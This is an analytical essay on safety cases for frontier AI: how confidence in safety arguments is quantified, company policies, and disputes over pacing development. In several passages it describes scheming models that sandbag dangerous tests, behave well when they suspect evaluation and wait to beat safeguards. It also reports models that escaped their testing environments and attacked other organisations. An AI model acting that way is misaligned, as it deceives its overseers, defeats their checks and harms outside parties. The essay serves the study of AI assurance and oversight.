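Suppose the expert wants to claim a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 and has evidence for 1 in 10,000. The doubt can be at most about 0.0009, so the expert has to be about 99.91 per cent confident. At 99.90 per cent, the worst-case failure probability is about 1.1 in 1,000 and the claim fails. Even an expert who believed the system was perfect, so that *y* was zero, would need 99.9 per cent confidence to make the same claim. The doubt can never be larger than the failure probability claimed, so for a claim of 1 in 10 million it can be at most 1 in 10 million.

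It's hard to see how anyone could tell 99.90 per cent confidence from 99.91. The assumption that a faulty system always fails is also extreme. If the hospital's committee were 95 per cent sure that the error rate was at most 1 in 10,000, the worst case on that assumption would be about one harmful error in every 20 recommendations, which the nurses would notice within hours.

Test results largely solve this second problem. After 1,000 independent clean tests that resemble real use, the committee can rule out a system that always fails. The worst remaining possibility is a system that fails about once in 900 recommendations, because a much worse one would probably have failed a test. Weighting the possibilities by their probabilities gives an overall worst case of about 1.2 harmful errors in 10,000 recommendations. More tests would bring this closer to 1 in 10,000 but never below it, so the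 committee would have to start with evidence for a rate better than its threshold.

That works only if the tests could have exposed the fault, which they may not do if a language model recognises them.

### Counting the doubts removed

Other engineers prefer to address doubts rather than quantify them. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of the Software Engineering Institute developed a method called eliminative argumentation, in which people become more confident in a claim by listing the reasons to doubt it, called defeaters, and eliminating them one at a time.

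Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a report of overdoses at another hospital with the same system. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself, such as the discovery that the blood sugar meters in the trial were badly calibrated. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For instance, the trial's results may be accurate but come from a ward whose patients were unusually healthy.

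Goodenough and colleagues also proposed a score for confidence. If the hospital has found 12 defeaters and resolved 9, its confidence is 9 out of 12. They call this a Baconian probability, but it isn't an ordinary probability and doesn't mean 75 per cent. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) note in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* that confidence is supposed to grow with each doubt resolved, but that the method doesn't define by how much.

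The score is easy to abuse. The hospital could add ten trivial worries, answer them all and report 19 out of 22 without addressing the three serious ones. A team that never looked for doubts has none outstanding. When an honest team discovers a new problem, its score falls, even though it now understands the system better.

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether answering a doubt should make people more confident than they were before anyone raised it. The answer probably depends on what they believed at the start. If the committee had already allowed for some unknown problem with the insulin supply, learning that the ward stocks only the standard strength should make them more confident than before. If the problem had never occurred to them, learning this may only restore their original confidence.

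The list of doubts is much more useful than the score, because a reviewer can notice what is missing from it and ask to see how the hospital dealt with each doubt.

### Could any doubt change the decision?

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have worked for decades on the safety of critical computer systems, set a stricter standard in a method they call Assurance 2.0. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) notes that if a system has run for a given time without failing, then without other information it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Regulators still approve airliners with good reason, because they also know a great deal about how engineers designed and built the aircraft.

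The method organises that information with the aim of reaching indefeasible confidence, which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. This doesn't require certainty. The hospital may still be unsure whether a nurse will occasionally give a dose ten minutes late, provided it has checked that the delay would be harmless.

Barrett and colleagues describe three stages. First, the writers of the case build a positive argument in which, as far as possible, each claim follows strictly from the claims below it. They write down the conditions for each step as separate claims so that readers can challenge them, and they judge whether the evidence is strong enough to treat the lowest claims as true. Next, they and others search for defeaters, and change the argument or the system until they have answered them. Finally, they assess the risk from any remaining doubts, and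 somebody has to accept that risk explicitly.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest weighing evidence by comparing how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a safe dosing system would pass a certain test 99 times in 100. A pass is strong evidence that the system is safe if a dangerous one would pass only once in 100 attempts, but it hardly supports the claim if a dangerous one would pass 90 times. The comparison is useful because a high probability for the claim might reflect only what the committee believed before the test.

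*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) also recommends writing a countercase, an argument that the system is not safe. One purpose is to counter confirmation bias, the habit of reading evidence as support for what one already thinks. Developers writing about their own product are especially prone to it. Barrett and colleagues compare the process to a trial, where nobody expects the defence lawyer to be impartial because the prosecutor will argue the other side. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch.

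Assurance 2.0 deals with the laboratory mix-up better than the reliability condition does. Learning that the technician had loaded the wrong version would change the committee's decision, so their confidence was not indefeasible, however reliable the laboratory was. But the committee didn't know about the mix-up, and they can vouch only for how they handled the doubts that somebody raised.

The standard also depends on which doubts count as credible and how much evidence counts as weighty. Barrett and colleagues found no figures for the amount of evidence, and no procedure for assessing the risk from leftover doubts. For frontier AI, that assessment can become circular. A company that can't foresee every new kind of cyberattack may promise to monitor for them after release. A reviewer will doubt whether the monitoring would catch an attack nobody has thought of. Assurance 2.0 then requires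 the company to estimate the risk of missing one, but the company can't do this well because it can't foresee such attacks, which is why it relied on monitoring.

### Can anyone score an argument?

An executive who has to approve a release may still want one number. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate it, usually by giving each lowest-level claim a probability and combining these into a figure for the top-level claim. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway published a review of 12 such proposals. They found that the inventors had mostly illustrated their methods with examples, rarely testing them by experiment or against past cases, and that some of the methods produced absurd results.

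In one proposal, the claim that a system was safe depended on having a complete list of its hazards. With 85 per cent confidence that the list was complete, the method gave 89.5 per cent confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the first figure to 0.01 per cent, meaning the list was almost certainly incomplete, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4 per cent. In other methods, overall confidence could stay high when one claim was almost certainly false, as long as 19 others were strong.

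In 2015, Graydon raised a related doubt about whether writing safety arguments in formal logic would improve them enough to be worthwhile, and warned that it could exclude reviewers who don't read logic. Practitioners seem to share the scepticism about scores. Of the 19 interviewed by Diemert and colleagues, Barrett and colleagues report that 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

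Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that their method avoids these results because they calculate confidence only after people have checked that the argument is sound. Anyone who thought a list of hazards was almost certainly incomplete would reject an argument that relied on it, so the calculation would never begin. That answers the most embarrassing examples, but without the missing trials nobody knows whether arguments scored at 95 per cent are right more often than those scored at 80 per cent.

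Barrett and colleagues tried the approach on frontier AI. They took a published template for arguing that a model can't do serious harm through cyberattacks, and expanded one small part, the claim that a company would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. That claim rests on three others: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five days, and the company then shuts the model down within one day. Each of the three has some evidence and a condition on that evidence, and another condition links the three to the main claim, so there are seven probabilities to estimate.

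Multiplying all seven, using made-up values between 60 and 90 per cent, gave a confidence of about 17 per cent. A more cautious rule, which adds up the doubts instead, left no confidence at all because they came to more than 100 per cent. To reach 95 per cent for the main claim, each of the seven would have to be about 99.3 per cent certain, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be that sure that, for example, executives would switch off a profitable product within a day. A full safety case would have many more parts.

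To get less arbitrary estimates, they adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make forecasts, see a summary of what the others thought and revise their own. In place of human experts, they used 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of Metaculus, a forecasting website. The panel then gave a probability of 67 per cent to the doubt that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down, and 19 per cent to the doubt that models scheme and get round further training.

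When the researchers repeated the whole procedure ten times, the answers typically varied by only four to seven percentage points. The estimates are therefore reproducible, which Barrett and colleagues rightly value, but 50 copies of one model can all make the same mistake. Success at forecasting world events is also weak evidence that a model can judge safety cases, for which there is no list of known answers. A newer model would probably forecast better but still have both problems.

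The numbers were more helpful for comparisons. In the invented example, resolving the doubt about slow detection raised confidence in the seven-day claim from 17 to 25 per cent, while resolving the doubt about executives raised it only to 20 per cent. A team short of time could reasonably start with detection. Like Bloomfield and Rushby before them, Barrett and colleagues conclude that such figures are useful for this kind of choice but not as an absolute measure of confidence. They suggest that a detailed understanding shared by developers and regulators may be the most realistic goal, which is close to Möller's idea of safety as the best judgement informed people can share.

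### A revised way to combine doubts

In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either of the rules that Barrett and colleagues used, except in special circumstances. Under both rules, every extra claim lowers the total confidence, so a thorough argument scores worse than a less thorough one. In the new method, the choice of rule depends on how the claims support each other.

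Sometimes two claims separately support the same conclusion. If testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an independent analysis of the code gives 90 per cent, the doubts are 5 and 10 per cent. Multiplying them leaves a doubt of 0.5 per cent, so confidence rises to 99.5 per cent. This holds only if the two methods are independent. If we are only 90 per cent sure of that, the total falls to about 89.5 per cent, which is lower than the confidence from testing alone.

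When claims cover separate situations, the method averages the confidence in each, weighted by its share of the concern. Suppose one hazard accounts for 60 per cent of the concern, another for 30 per cent and everything else for 10 per cent, and confidence that the system is safe is 90, 95 and 80 per cent respectively. The weighted average is 90.5 per cent. This is a reasonable measure of confidence that the system will cope with whichever situation arises. But if the top claim is that the system is safe in all three, confidence in that claim can't exceed 80 per cent, because there is only an 80 per cent chance that the system is safe in the last.

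Bloomfield and Rushby still multiply confidence along a chain of steps that must all succeed, and they introduce such chains with Barrett and colleagues' seven-day example, so the 99.3 per cent requirement still holds for that claim. But confidence need not keep falling as a safety case grows, because a developer can add independent support as well as more steps.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of a real safety case, in which Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly at those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. They reported no numerical scores because the probabilities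 would have been too subjective and the evidence overlapped. They also did not assess confidence in the top claim, because too many defeaters were unresolved. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable because it made them think, but found little direct use for its outputs.

### More harm, less room for doubt

In established industries, standards require more evidence when the danger is greater. The standard for aircraft software, for example, has five levels, and engineers must do more work for software whose failure could bring down the plane. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues found no equivalent for frontier AI, so each developer had to decide how sure to be.

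Ord and colleagues' formula offers a rough guide. Suppose the hospital's best estimate is one harmful error in 20,000 recommendations, but the rate would be about 1 in 1,000 if its safety argument were wrong. To stay within its overall threshold of 1 in 10,000, the hospital needs to be about 95 per cent confident in the argument.

Buhl and colleagues' sketch sets a limit on the yearly chance of catastrophe of below 1 in 10 million. Suppose a developer argues that the risk is half that, and that the chance of a catastrophe would be 1 in 100 a year if the argument were wrong. To stay within the limit, the chance that the argument is wrong must be below about 1 in 200,000. Given the collider example, it would be rash to claim that much confidence in any single argument, and no method described here can justify it.

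The developer can do more by making a mistake less likely to lead to disaster. If separate safeguards cut the chance of disaster under a flawed argument from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the tolerable chance of a flaw rises to about 1 in 2,000. That is still demanding, but no longer ridiculous. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, another recent work by Bloomfield and Rushby, argues for trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler parts that engineers can check thoroughly. The hospital's cap of 20 units is such a part. A general-purpose model is harder to guard, because no simple program can recognise harmful advice, and a second AI that does the job may have the same blind spots as the first.

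## Safety cases for frontier AI, and the dispute over them

The developer of a frontier model has to choose which harms its safety case will cover, whereas the hospital knows what its dosing system is for and what harm it could do. Clymer and colleagues considered only catastrophes, which they defined as billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. A chatbot that occasionally persuaded a lonely user to do something foolish would usually pass under that definition.

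Feakins and colleagues find this cut-off hard to apply. Training can leave a model with a goal slightly different from the one its developer intended. They ask whether that flaw becomes a hazard only when it could cost billions of dollars, or only in a superintelligent model, and who decides. In safety engineering, the flaw is a hazard from the start, and how much damage it could do affects only the risk. A developer who used the term this way would record the flaw early, while it was still easy to fix.

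Nobody has settled how unlikely a catastrophe must be. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allowed a chance of one in ten million a year for an event that kills 1,000 people. In January 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposed that a company should keep its total existential risk below 0.25 per cent, or 1 in 400, over its lifetime. Existential risk here means the chance of human extinction or of people permanently losing control of their future. For a company that lasts 25 years, Greenblatt's limit averages 1 in 10,000 a year. That is a thousand times looser than the limit in the sketch, and for a far worse harm, so a model could be safe enough under one limit and far from it under the other. Neither figure is a standard, since Buhl and colleagues were illustrating a format and Greenblatt acknowledged that he was guessing.

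### What would defeat each argument

A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause the harm in question, citing tests in which the model fails at dangerous tasks even though the testers did their best to help it succeed. A single success defeats this claim, as does a good reason to think that the testers missed a better prompt or that the model failed on purpose.

The argument also stops working as models improve. On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI announced preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. If Astra does meet it, OpenAI can't argue that the model lacks those skills.

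The developer can then argue that safeguards would stop the model from doing harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest dividing the system into subsystems, such as a model together with a filter that checks its output. The developer first argues that no subsystem is likely to cause a catastrophe alone, and then that no combination is. Combinations are easy to neglect. For example, if one AI agent writes a program and another approves it, a mistake by one might cause harm only if the other makes a matching mistake.

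This argument can fail if there is even one way around the safeguards, and OpenAI's models found one in 2026. They escaped their testing environments and attacked other organisations, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The best-known target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

A developer who can't rely on a model being incapable of harm, or on safeguards to prevent it, has to argue that the model would not do the harm even if it could. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on a training method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, in the hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend. The sketch makes four main claims: the system has become good at debating, being good at debating means it is mostly honest, it will not become much less honest in use,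 and its users can tolerate some errors.

The link between debating and honesty seems the weakest. A system can debate well without being honest, just as a barrister can argue well for a guilty client. If the judge has a blind spot, training will reward a system for exploiting it. The sketch lists open research problems that researchers would have to solve before the argument could be compelling. The claim about errors also restricts where a developer can use the argument. A research assistant that misleads its users once in 10,000 answers may be acceptable, but not if one misleading answer could start an epidemic.

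Misbehaviour in practice counts against this kind of argument too. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced a new process for staff to report them. Six incidents might be a tiny fraction of all the times the company ran its models. Still, a developer who had argued that a model would not misbehave would have to argue instead that it rarely does, and would need to know how often it misbehaves.

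Developers can combine these arguments, but the combination may be weaker than it looks, because deception by the model could undermine all three at once. A model that secretly pursued its own goals might fail dangerous tasks on purpose, behave well whenever it suspected a test, and leave the safeguards alone until it had a good chance of beating them.

### From the claim to the evidence

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) outlines a possible inability argument for cyberattacks. The argument's main claim is that the model's abilities don't create an unacceptable cyber risk. To support it, the developer lists risk models, which describe who might attack what and how the AI would help. For each risk model, the developer chooses proxy tasks to stand in for real attacks that nobody is allowed to try. The developer then sets the test conditions, such as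 the tools available to the model, and reports the results.

Suppose one risk model is a criminal with few technical skills who wants to shut down a water company. The proxy task is to break into a copy of the company's control software, and the model fails in all 100 attempts. To get from this result back to the main claim, the developer has to argue that:

- no other prompt or tool would have let the model succeed;
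- a model that can't break into the copy can't break into the real software;
- the list of attackers and targets leaves out nothing important;
- any risk that remains is acceptable.

By themselves, 100 failures don't rule out a success rate of nearly 3 per cent, and a criminal can try more than 100 times. The proxy task should also be easier than the real attack. If it is harder, the model could fail every test and still be able to shut off the water.

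Feakins and colleagues found a fault in the template. It claims that the AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack and supports this directly with evidence, without an argument linking the evidence to the claim. That argument is the difficult part, because test results can show that a model failed at attacks the testers thought of, but not that it would fail at novel ones. "No risk" is also a much stronger claim than the template needs, since its main claim is only that the risk is acceptable.

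The template is intended as a proof of concept. One strength is that a critic can identify the exact claim that lacks support, which would be harder with a 200-page report of test scores.

### What the companies ask of themselves

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says it wants structured safety documents before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability, which makes it hard to be as rigorous as the aviation and nuclear industries.

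*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's guidelines. The documents should cover how the company trains the model to behave, how it confines the model during training, and how it monitors for problems. For example, staff should look for flawed training exercises that let a model earn rewards by cheating, and should track whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

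A member of another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. The argument then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The leaders in charge of training are accountable for the argument and for any incident, and this affects their performance reviews. If somebody finds a problem that might invalidate the argument, such as a new security vulnerability, the company should be ready to pause every affected run.

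These rules are sensible, and some are stricter than those of older industries, where one engineer rarely has a veto. Using the word "aspirational" is also honest, but a company can work towards an aspirational goal indefinitely, and in the meantime the guidelines leave OpenAI to judge its own arguments.

They also start earlier than the company's previous rules. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. The framework's risk assessments apply to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally that might get round human oversight. The attack on Hugging Face came from models under test, so a safety case written just before release would have been too late.

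Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also put versions of the idea into their policies. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, Anthropic's policy in 2025 called for an "affirmative case" for sufficiently capable models. The case had to identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. At Google DeepMind, when a model reached an alert threshold, internal councils had to review and approve the response plan. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* that Anthropic weakened its policy in February 2026 under competitive pressure.

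Early company policies generally went further by setting conditions under which the developer would halt development if its safeguards were not good enough. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, describes these commitments. A promise to stop gives a safety case its force, because without one nothing happens when the argument fails.

Outsiders have little way to check any of this. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, wrote that no company was making public safety claims that adequately covered the important questions about losing control of AI. Most of the claims they did make were too vague to verify or disprove. Tang's *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) adds that nobody outside a company can confirm that it released the same model it tested. Outsiders therefore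 could not discover a mix-up like the laboratory's over versions 3 and 4 of the hospital's AI.

### Greenblatt's ceiling

Greenblatt argued in January 2025 that companies would probably fail to make strong enough safety cases for the most dangerous systems, and would carry on without them. The argument concerned AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work.

The ceiling of 0.25 per cent is a guess at the risk that most people would find roughly acceptable if developers faced no pressure from rivals to move faster. Greenblatt weighed it against the harm of delay. About 0.7 per cent of the world's population dies each year, as do about 0.2 per cent of people under 50 in rich countries. If advanced AI could prevent many of these deaths, delaying it to make it safer would lead to more deaths in the meantime.

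No formula connects those figures to the ceiling. Greenblatt expects an AI takeover to kill slightly less than half of all people on average, so a 0.25 per cent risk means about 10 million expected deaths. About 56 million people die each year from all causes. Someone who counted only people now alive, and believed AI would soon end most disease, might therefore accept a higher risk, while someone who gave great weight to future generations would want a much lower one. Greenblatt is sympathetic to a limit of 1 per cent, and says it should ideally cover the whole industry, with companies trading shares of it.

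To stay under the ceiling, a company would have to rule out scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while pretending to cooperate. Greenblatt thinks that if all the evidence turned out well, it might be reasonable to put the chance of scheming at about 3 per cent. He sees only about a 15 per cent chance of the evidence turning out that well.

The company would then need more evidence to get from 3 per cent to 0.25 per cent. Bayes' rule shows how much. The odds of scheming start at 3 to 97 and have to fall to 0.25 to 99.75, so the evidence has to shrink them by a factor of

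(3 ÷ 97) ÷ (0.25 ÷ 99.75) ≈ 12.

Greenblatt gives the figure as 13, so the company needs to observe something that an honest model is about 12 times as likely to produce as a scheming one. If an honest model would pass a test 99 times in 100, a scheming model would have to pass it no more than about 8 times in 100. Such a test is hard to design because a scheming model will be trying to pass it.

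The company could also leave the chance of scheming at 3 per cent and show that its safeguards would contain a scheming model. Greenblatt estimates a 40 per cent chance, roughly, that this can't reduce risk tenfold without safeguards so burdensome that the company could no longer compete. For a fourfold reduction, the estimate is about 25 per cent.

The calculation assumes that every uncontained scheming model would cause an existential catastrophe. If only one in three would, the starting risk would be 1 per cent, and a fourfold reduction would be enough. But it isn't obvious how a company could show that its scheming model was one of the less harmful ones.

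Greenblatt also distinguishes an 80 per cent chance of safety from being sure of safety in 80 per cent of cases. Suppose a company trains five models and one of them is a schemer. If no test can tell them apart, each has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and the company can't make a strong case for any of them. If a test can pick out the schemer, the company can make a strong case for the other four. Greenblatt thinks the world is more like the first situation, in which most models may well be safe but their developers won't be able to show it.

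Besides addressing the risk of scheming, the company would have to stop anyone, including the most capable governments, from stealing the model. Greenblatt doubted that any company could do so within four years. Earlier AI systems might speed up this work. A year with AI that triples the rate of research and another with AI that multiplies it by ten might, after losses, add about six years' worth of effort. But about five of those six years would come from the more powerful AI, which would need a strong safety case of its own before anybody could trust its work.

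Greenblatt therefore gave companies less than a 20 per cent chance of making such safety cases if AI of this kind arrived within four years. But Greenblatt would not want an unusually careful company to stop for lack of one. More reckless rivals would continue, and the company could no longer use its own AI to reduce the danger from theirs. Greenblatt recognises that every company can tell itself that it is the careful one.

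### What has happened since

AI that outperforms the best experts at everything does not yet exist, so nobody can tell whether the main forecast is right. The companies' behaviour so far mostly fits the forecast.

In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned run was on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. According to Ifeng's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), as of 29 September OpenAI had just announced a pause in training its newest models, after more reports of AI agents getting into sensitive systems. Cotra notes that Anthropic also slowed its training.

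These pauses were a real sacrifice, and they count against Greenblatt's forecast if it is read as saying that companies would never slow down. But the forecast was that companies would accept only short delays, and it allowed for a company stopping after it caught a model in the act of misbehaving. OpenAI's pause is consistent with that, since it came after the company's models had broken into other organisations, and OpenAI went on to release GPT-6 Astra.

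Part of Greenblatt's reasoning is now out of date, though. In early 2025, few companies had publicly accepted that slowing down might ever be right, and hardly any showed interest in coordinating with rivals. By late 2026, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition to pace the frontier, according to a letter by their former colleagues Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that all developers show they have adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass the first check.

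If all the leading companies had to stop together, none would lose much by stopping, and Greenblatt's main reason for expecting them to carry on would no longer apply. They would still need a way to tell when it was safe to start again.

### Did AI developers borrow the wrong part?

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the safety engineering tradition, object for a different reason. AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to nuclear power and aviation, where engineers manage risk from the first design to the final dismantling and record how they did it in the safety case. Writers on frontier AI have mostly adopted the document without the risk management behind it. Feakins and colleagues argue that unless they also adopt those industries' methods, they can't cite those industries' track record as a reason to trust the result.

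They compare frontier models with aircraft engines. An engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, rather than because it passed a test. Manufacturers do test engines, for instance against bird strikes, but the tests are one step among many. A typical safety argument for a frontier model is closer to "we looked for dangerous behaviour and didn't find any".

A frontier safety case in the older style would include a log of hazards and what the developer did about each. One such hazard is that a model helps someone make a chemical weapon. The model learned the chemistry from its training data, and the developer can't remove all of it, so the developer trains the model to refuse such requests. People can get around refusals, so the developer adds further training and filters. Some risk remains, and a named person has to decide whether to accept it or spend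 more on reducing it.

Feakins and colleagues give a real example of such a reduction. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive AI, used extra training to cut scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent, and the rest could count as residual risk. These figures measure how often models misbehaved in tests, so they shouldn't be compared with Greenblatt's 3 per cent, which is the chance that a model is a schemer at all. A skilled schemer would also do well in the tests.

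Clymer and colleagues can fairly reply that they chose to write about the decision to release a model and noted how a developer could adapt the framework to training. Feakins and colleagues think the two decisions are too closely connected to separate. OpenAI has since moved closer to their view. Besides the September guidelines, its *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November describes safeguards for research, use inside the company and public release.

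The complaint seems right but incomplete. A developer learns far more about a model by controlling how it is built than by questioning it at the end. But the older industries adopted safety cases without conclusive evidence that they work, so copying their methods more closely would not remove that uncertainty. Those methods also suited machines whose parts engineers understood. A nuclear plant is difficult mainly because it has many parts that interact in many ways. A frontier model has a fairly simple design, but nobody fully understands what it has learned, and it might work against the people checking it.

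### Does the engineering need more science?

Austin Long, a doctoral student among the same University of York researchers, took up that problem in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026). Long argues that applying the standard methods to advanced AI soon raises unsolved scientific questions.

An engineer starts by drawing a boundary between the system, which the engineer is responsible for, and its environment. The boundary needs to be large enough that someone is responsible for every risk, without making the engineer answer for things nobody can control. The engineer then states the conditions in which the system will operate, and usually considers harm from its intended use rather than from deliberate abuse.

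This could go wrong with an AI agent that can use the internet, rent servers and start copies of itself. A boundary around only the original program leaves the copies out of the safety case, while a boundary around every machine the agent might reach requires the developer to vouch for much of the internet. The conditions of use for a general-purpose model are also very broad, since they include almost anything people do with a computer. And a scheming model would be an adversary inside the boundary, which the method doesn't cover.

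Long connects these difficulties to agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. A good account of what a goal is would help a developer argue that a model has no dangerous ones.

Engineers don't always have to wait for a theory. People built safe steam boilers before they had a satisfactory theory of heat, by making them thicker and adding valves. A developer can likewise shrink the problem by keeping a model off the internet and giving it narrow tasks, so that the safeguards set the boundary of its operation. Feakins and colleagues also accept arguments in words where numbers aren't available, as safety engineers often do. Confinement works while the safeguards hold and customers are content with a confined model. It gives little assurance about a system that can find holes in its own confinement, and a company that wants to sell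 a general-purpose agent will not want to confine it much.

### Should a safety case decide when to stop?

Some people in the AI industry want to make safety cases compulsory. A company would have to convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control, and if it failed, it would have to halt development until it had answered their objections. Westover (2026) objects in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, "even in theory".

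That claim is strong, but the three arguments above give it some support. A developer can't argue that a dangerous model lacks dangerous abilities. Safeguards are hard to trust when the model may be better at computer security than the people who built the safeguards. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence if the model might recognise the tests. The claim is weaker for models that are dangerous in one respect but much less capable in others, since simple safeguards may well contain them.

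Westover expects auditors to face long, confusing arguments that require judgement, while companies press them to approve. Westover thinks the auditors will probably give in, and dangerous development would then continue as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". Auditors could also favour some companies over others, because nobody can write down exactly what a good case should contain.

Westover would object to the plan even if auditors could determine perfectly whether releasing a given model would cause direct harm, because a company could still develop dangerous methods, keep the models to itself and have the methods stolen. In October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems, though Anthropic said the intruders had not reached its models. Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, with untested brakes. In the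 meantime, Westover would slow everyone down with simpler rules, such as a limit on the computing power that companies use for AI research, or a ban on using any model for that research until it is six months old.

A major advantage of a limit on computing power is that an inspector can check it without determining whether a model is scheming. But somebody has to decide when to lift it. Westover would lift it once there is a science of building powerful AI safely. At that point a company will have to write a safety case, explaining with evidence why that science shows that its model is safe, and somebody will have to judge the explanation. So Westover has a good argument against relying on safety cases now, but gives little reason not to learn to write them.

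Cotra thinks outside investigators should focus more on finding out what a company's models do and how well its precautions work than on checking the company's argument, and should publish enough for other scientists to draw their own conclusions. This is hard to disagree with, although a rough safety case could help the investigators decide where to look. In the water company example, the most useful evidence would show whether a better tool would have let the model succeed, and many more tests with the same tools would add little.

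Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him as saying it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would require an agreement with China.

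A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. Amodei's promise also reverses that burden, because the company continues until somebody convinces it that safety is impossible, so it could carry on if it were merely unsure. Amodei does want some outside checks. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists principles for legislation that include compulsory risk assessments, audits, and evaluators inside each company with the same access as employees. That access would at least let somebody confirm which model the company had tested.

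### Arguments written to reassure

Long before anyone wrote a safety case for a language model, the loss of the Nimrod, with 14 people on board, showed how one can go wrong. Haddon-Cave's review (2009) found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's case assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown successfully for some thirty years, so they treated the work as paperwork. The contractor, BAE Systems, handed the case over with more than 40 per cent of the hazards still open, and the fire that destroyed the aircraft came from a design flaw that a careful study should have caught.

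Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, which is the purpose of a hazard analysis.

Feakins and colleagues note that Greenblatt has a similar worry about frontier AI and would rather see developers gather evidence of danger. Tests designed for a safety case may be useless if a bad result wouldn't change anybody's plans. Feakins and colleagues blame the way AI researchers have used safety cases, and think a proper record of hazards would prevent what engineers call "paper safety". But the Nimrod team kept a list of hazards and didn't finish dealing with them.

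Joshua Clymer, the lead author of the 2024 paper, expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. In remarks in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Clymer describes learning from the exercise that a fault can be too rare to show up in tests and still common enough to appear in use. This benefit doesn't depend on anyone believing the finished argument, but it mostly goes to people who are already trying to find faults.

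Clymer and colleagues also suggested that reviewers read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. This is a weak argument against using both. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend something very similar, called a countercase, and OpenAI's dissenting report is a version of it.

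Whether a dissenting report helps depends on how dissenters are treated. The Straits Times reports that two employees warned top executives about security months before OpenAI's models escaped from their tests. The executives told them testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. In October 2026, less than two weeks after publishing its guidelines, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its safety cases programme. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information and denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns. The three dispute this. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues warn the company's oversight committees that former colleagues are now afraid to speak openly.

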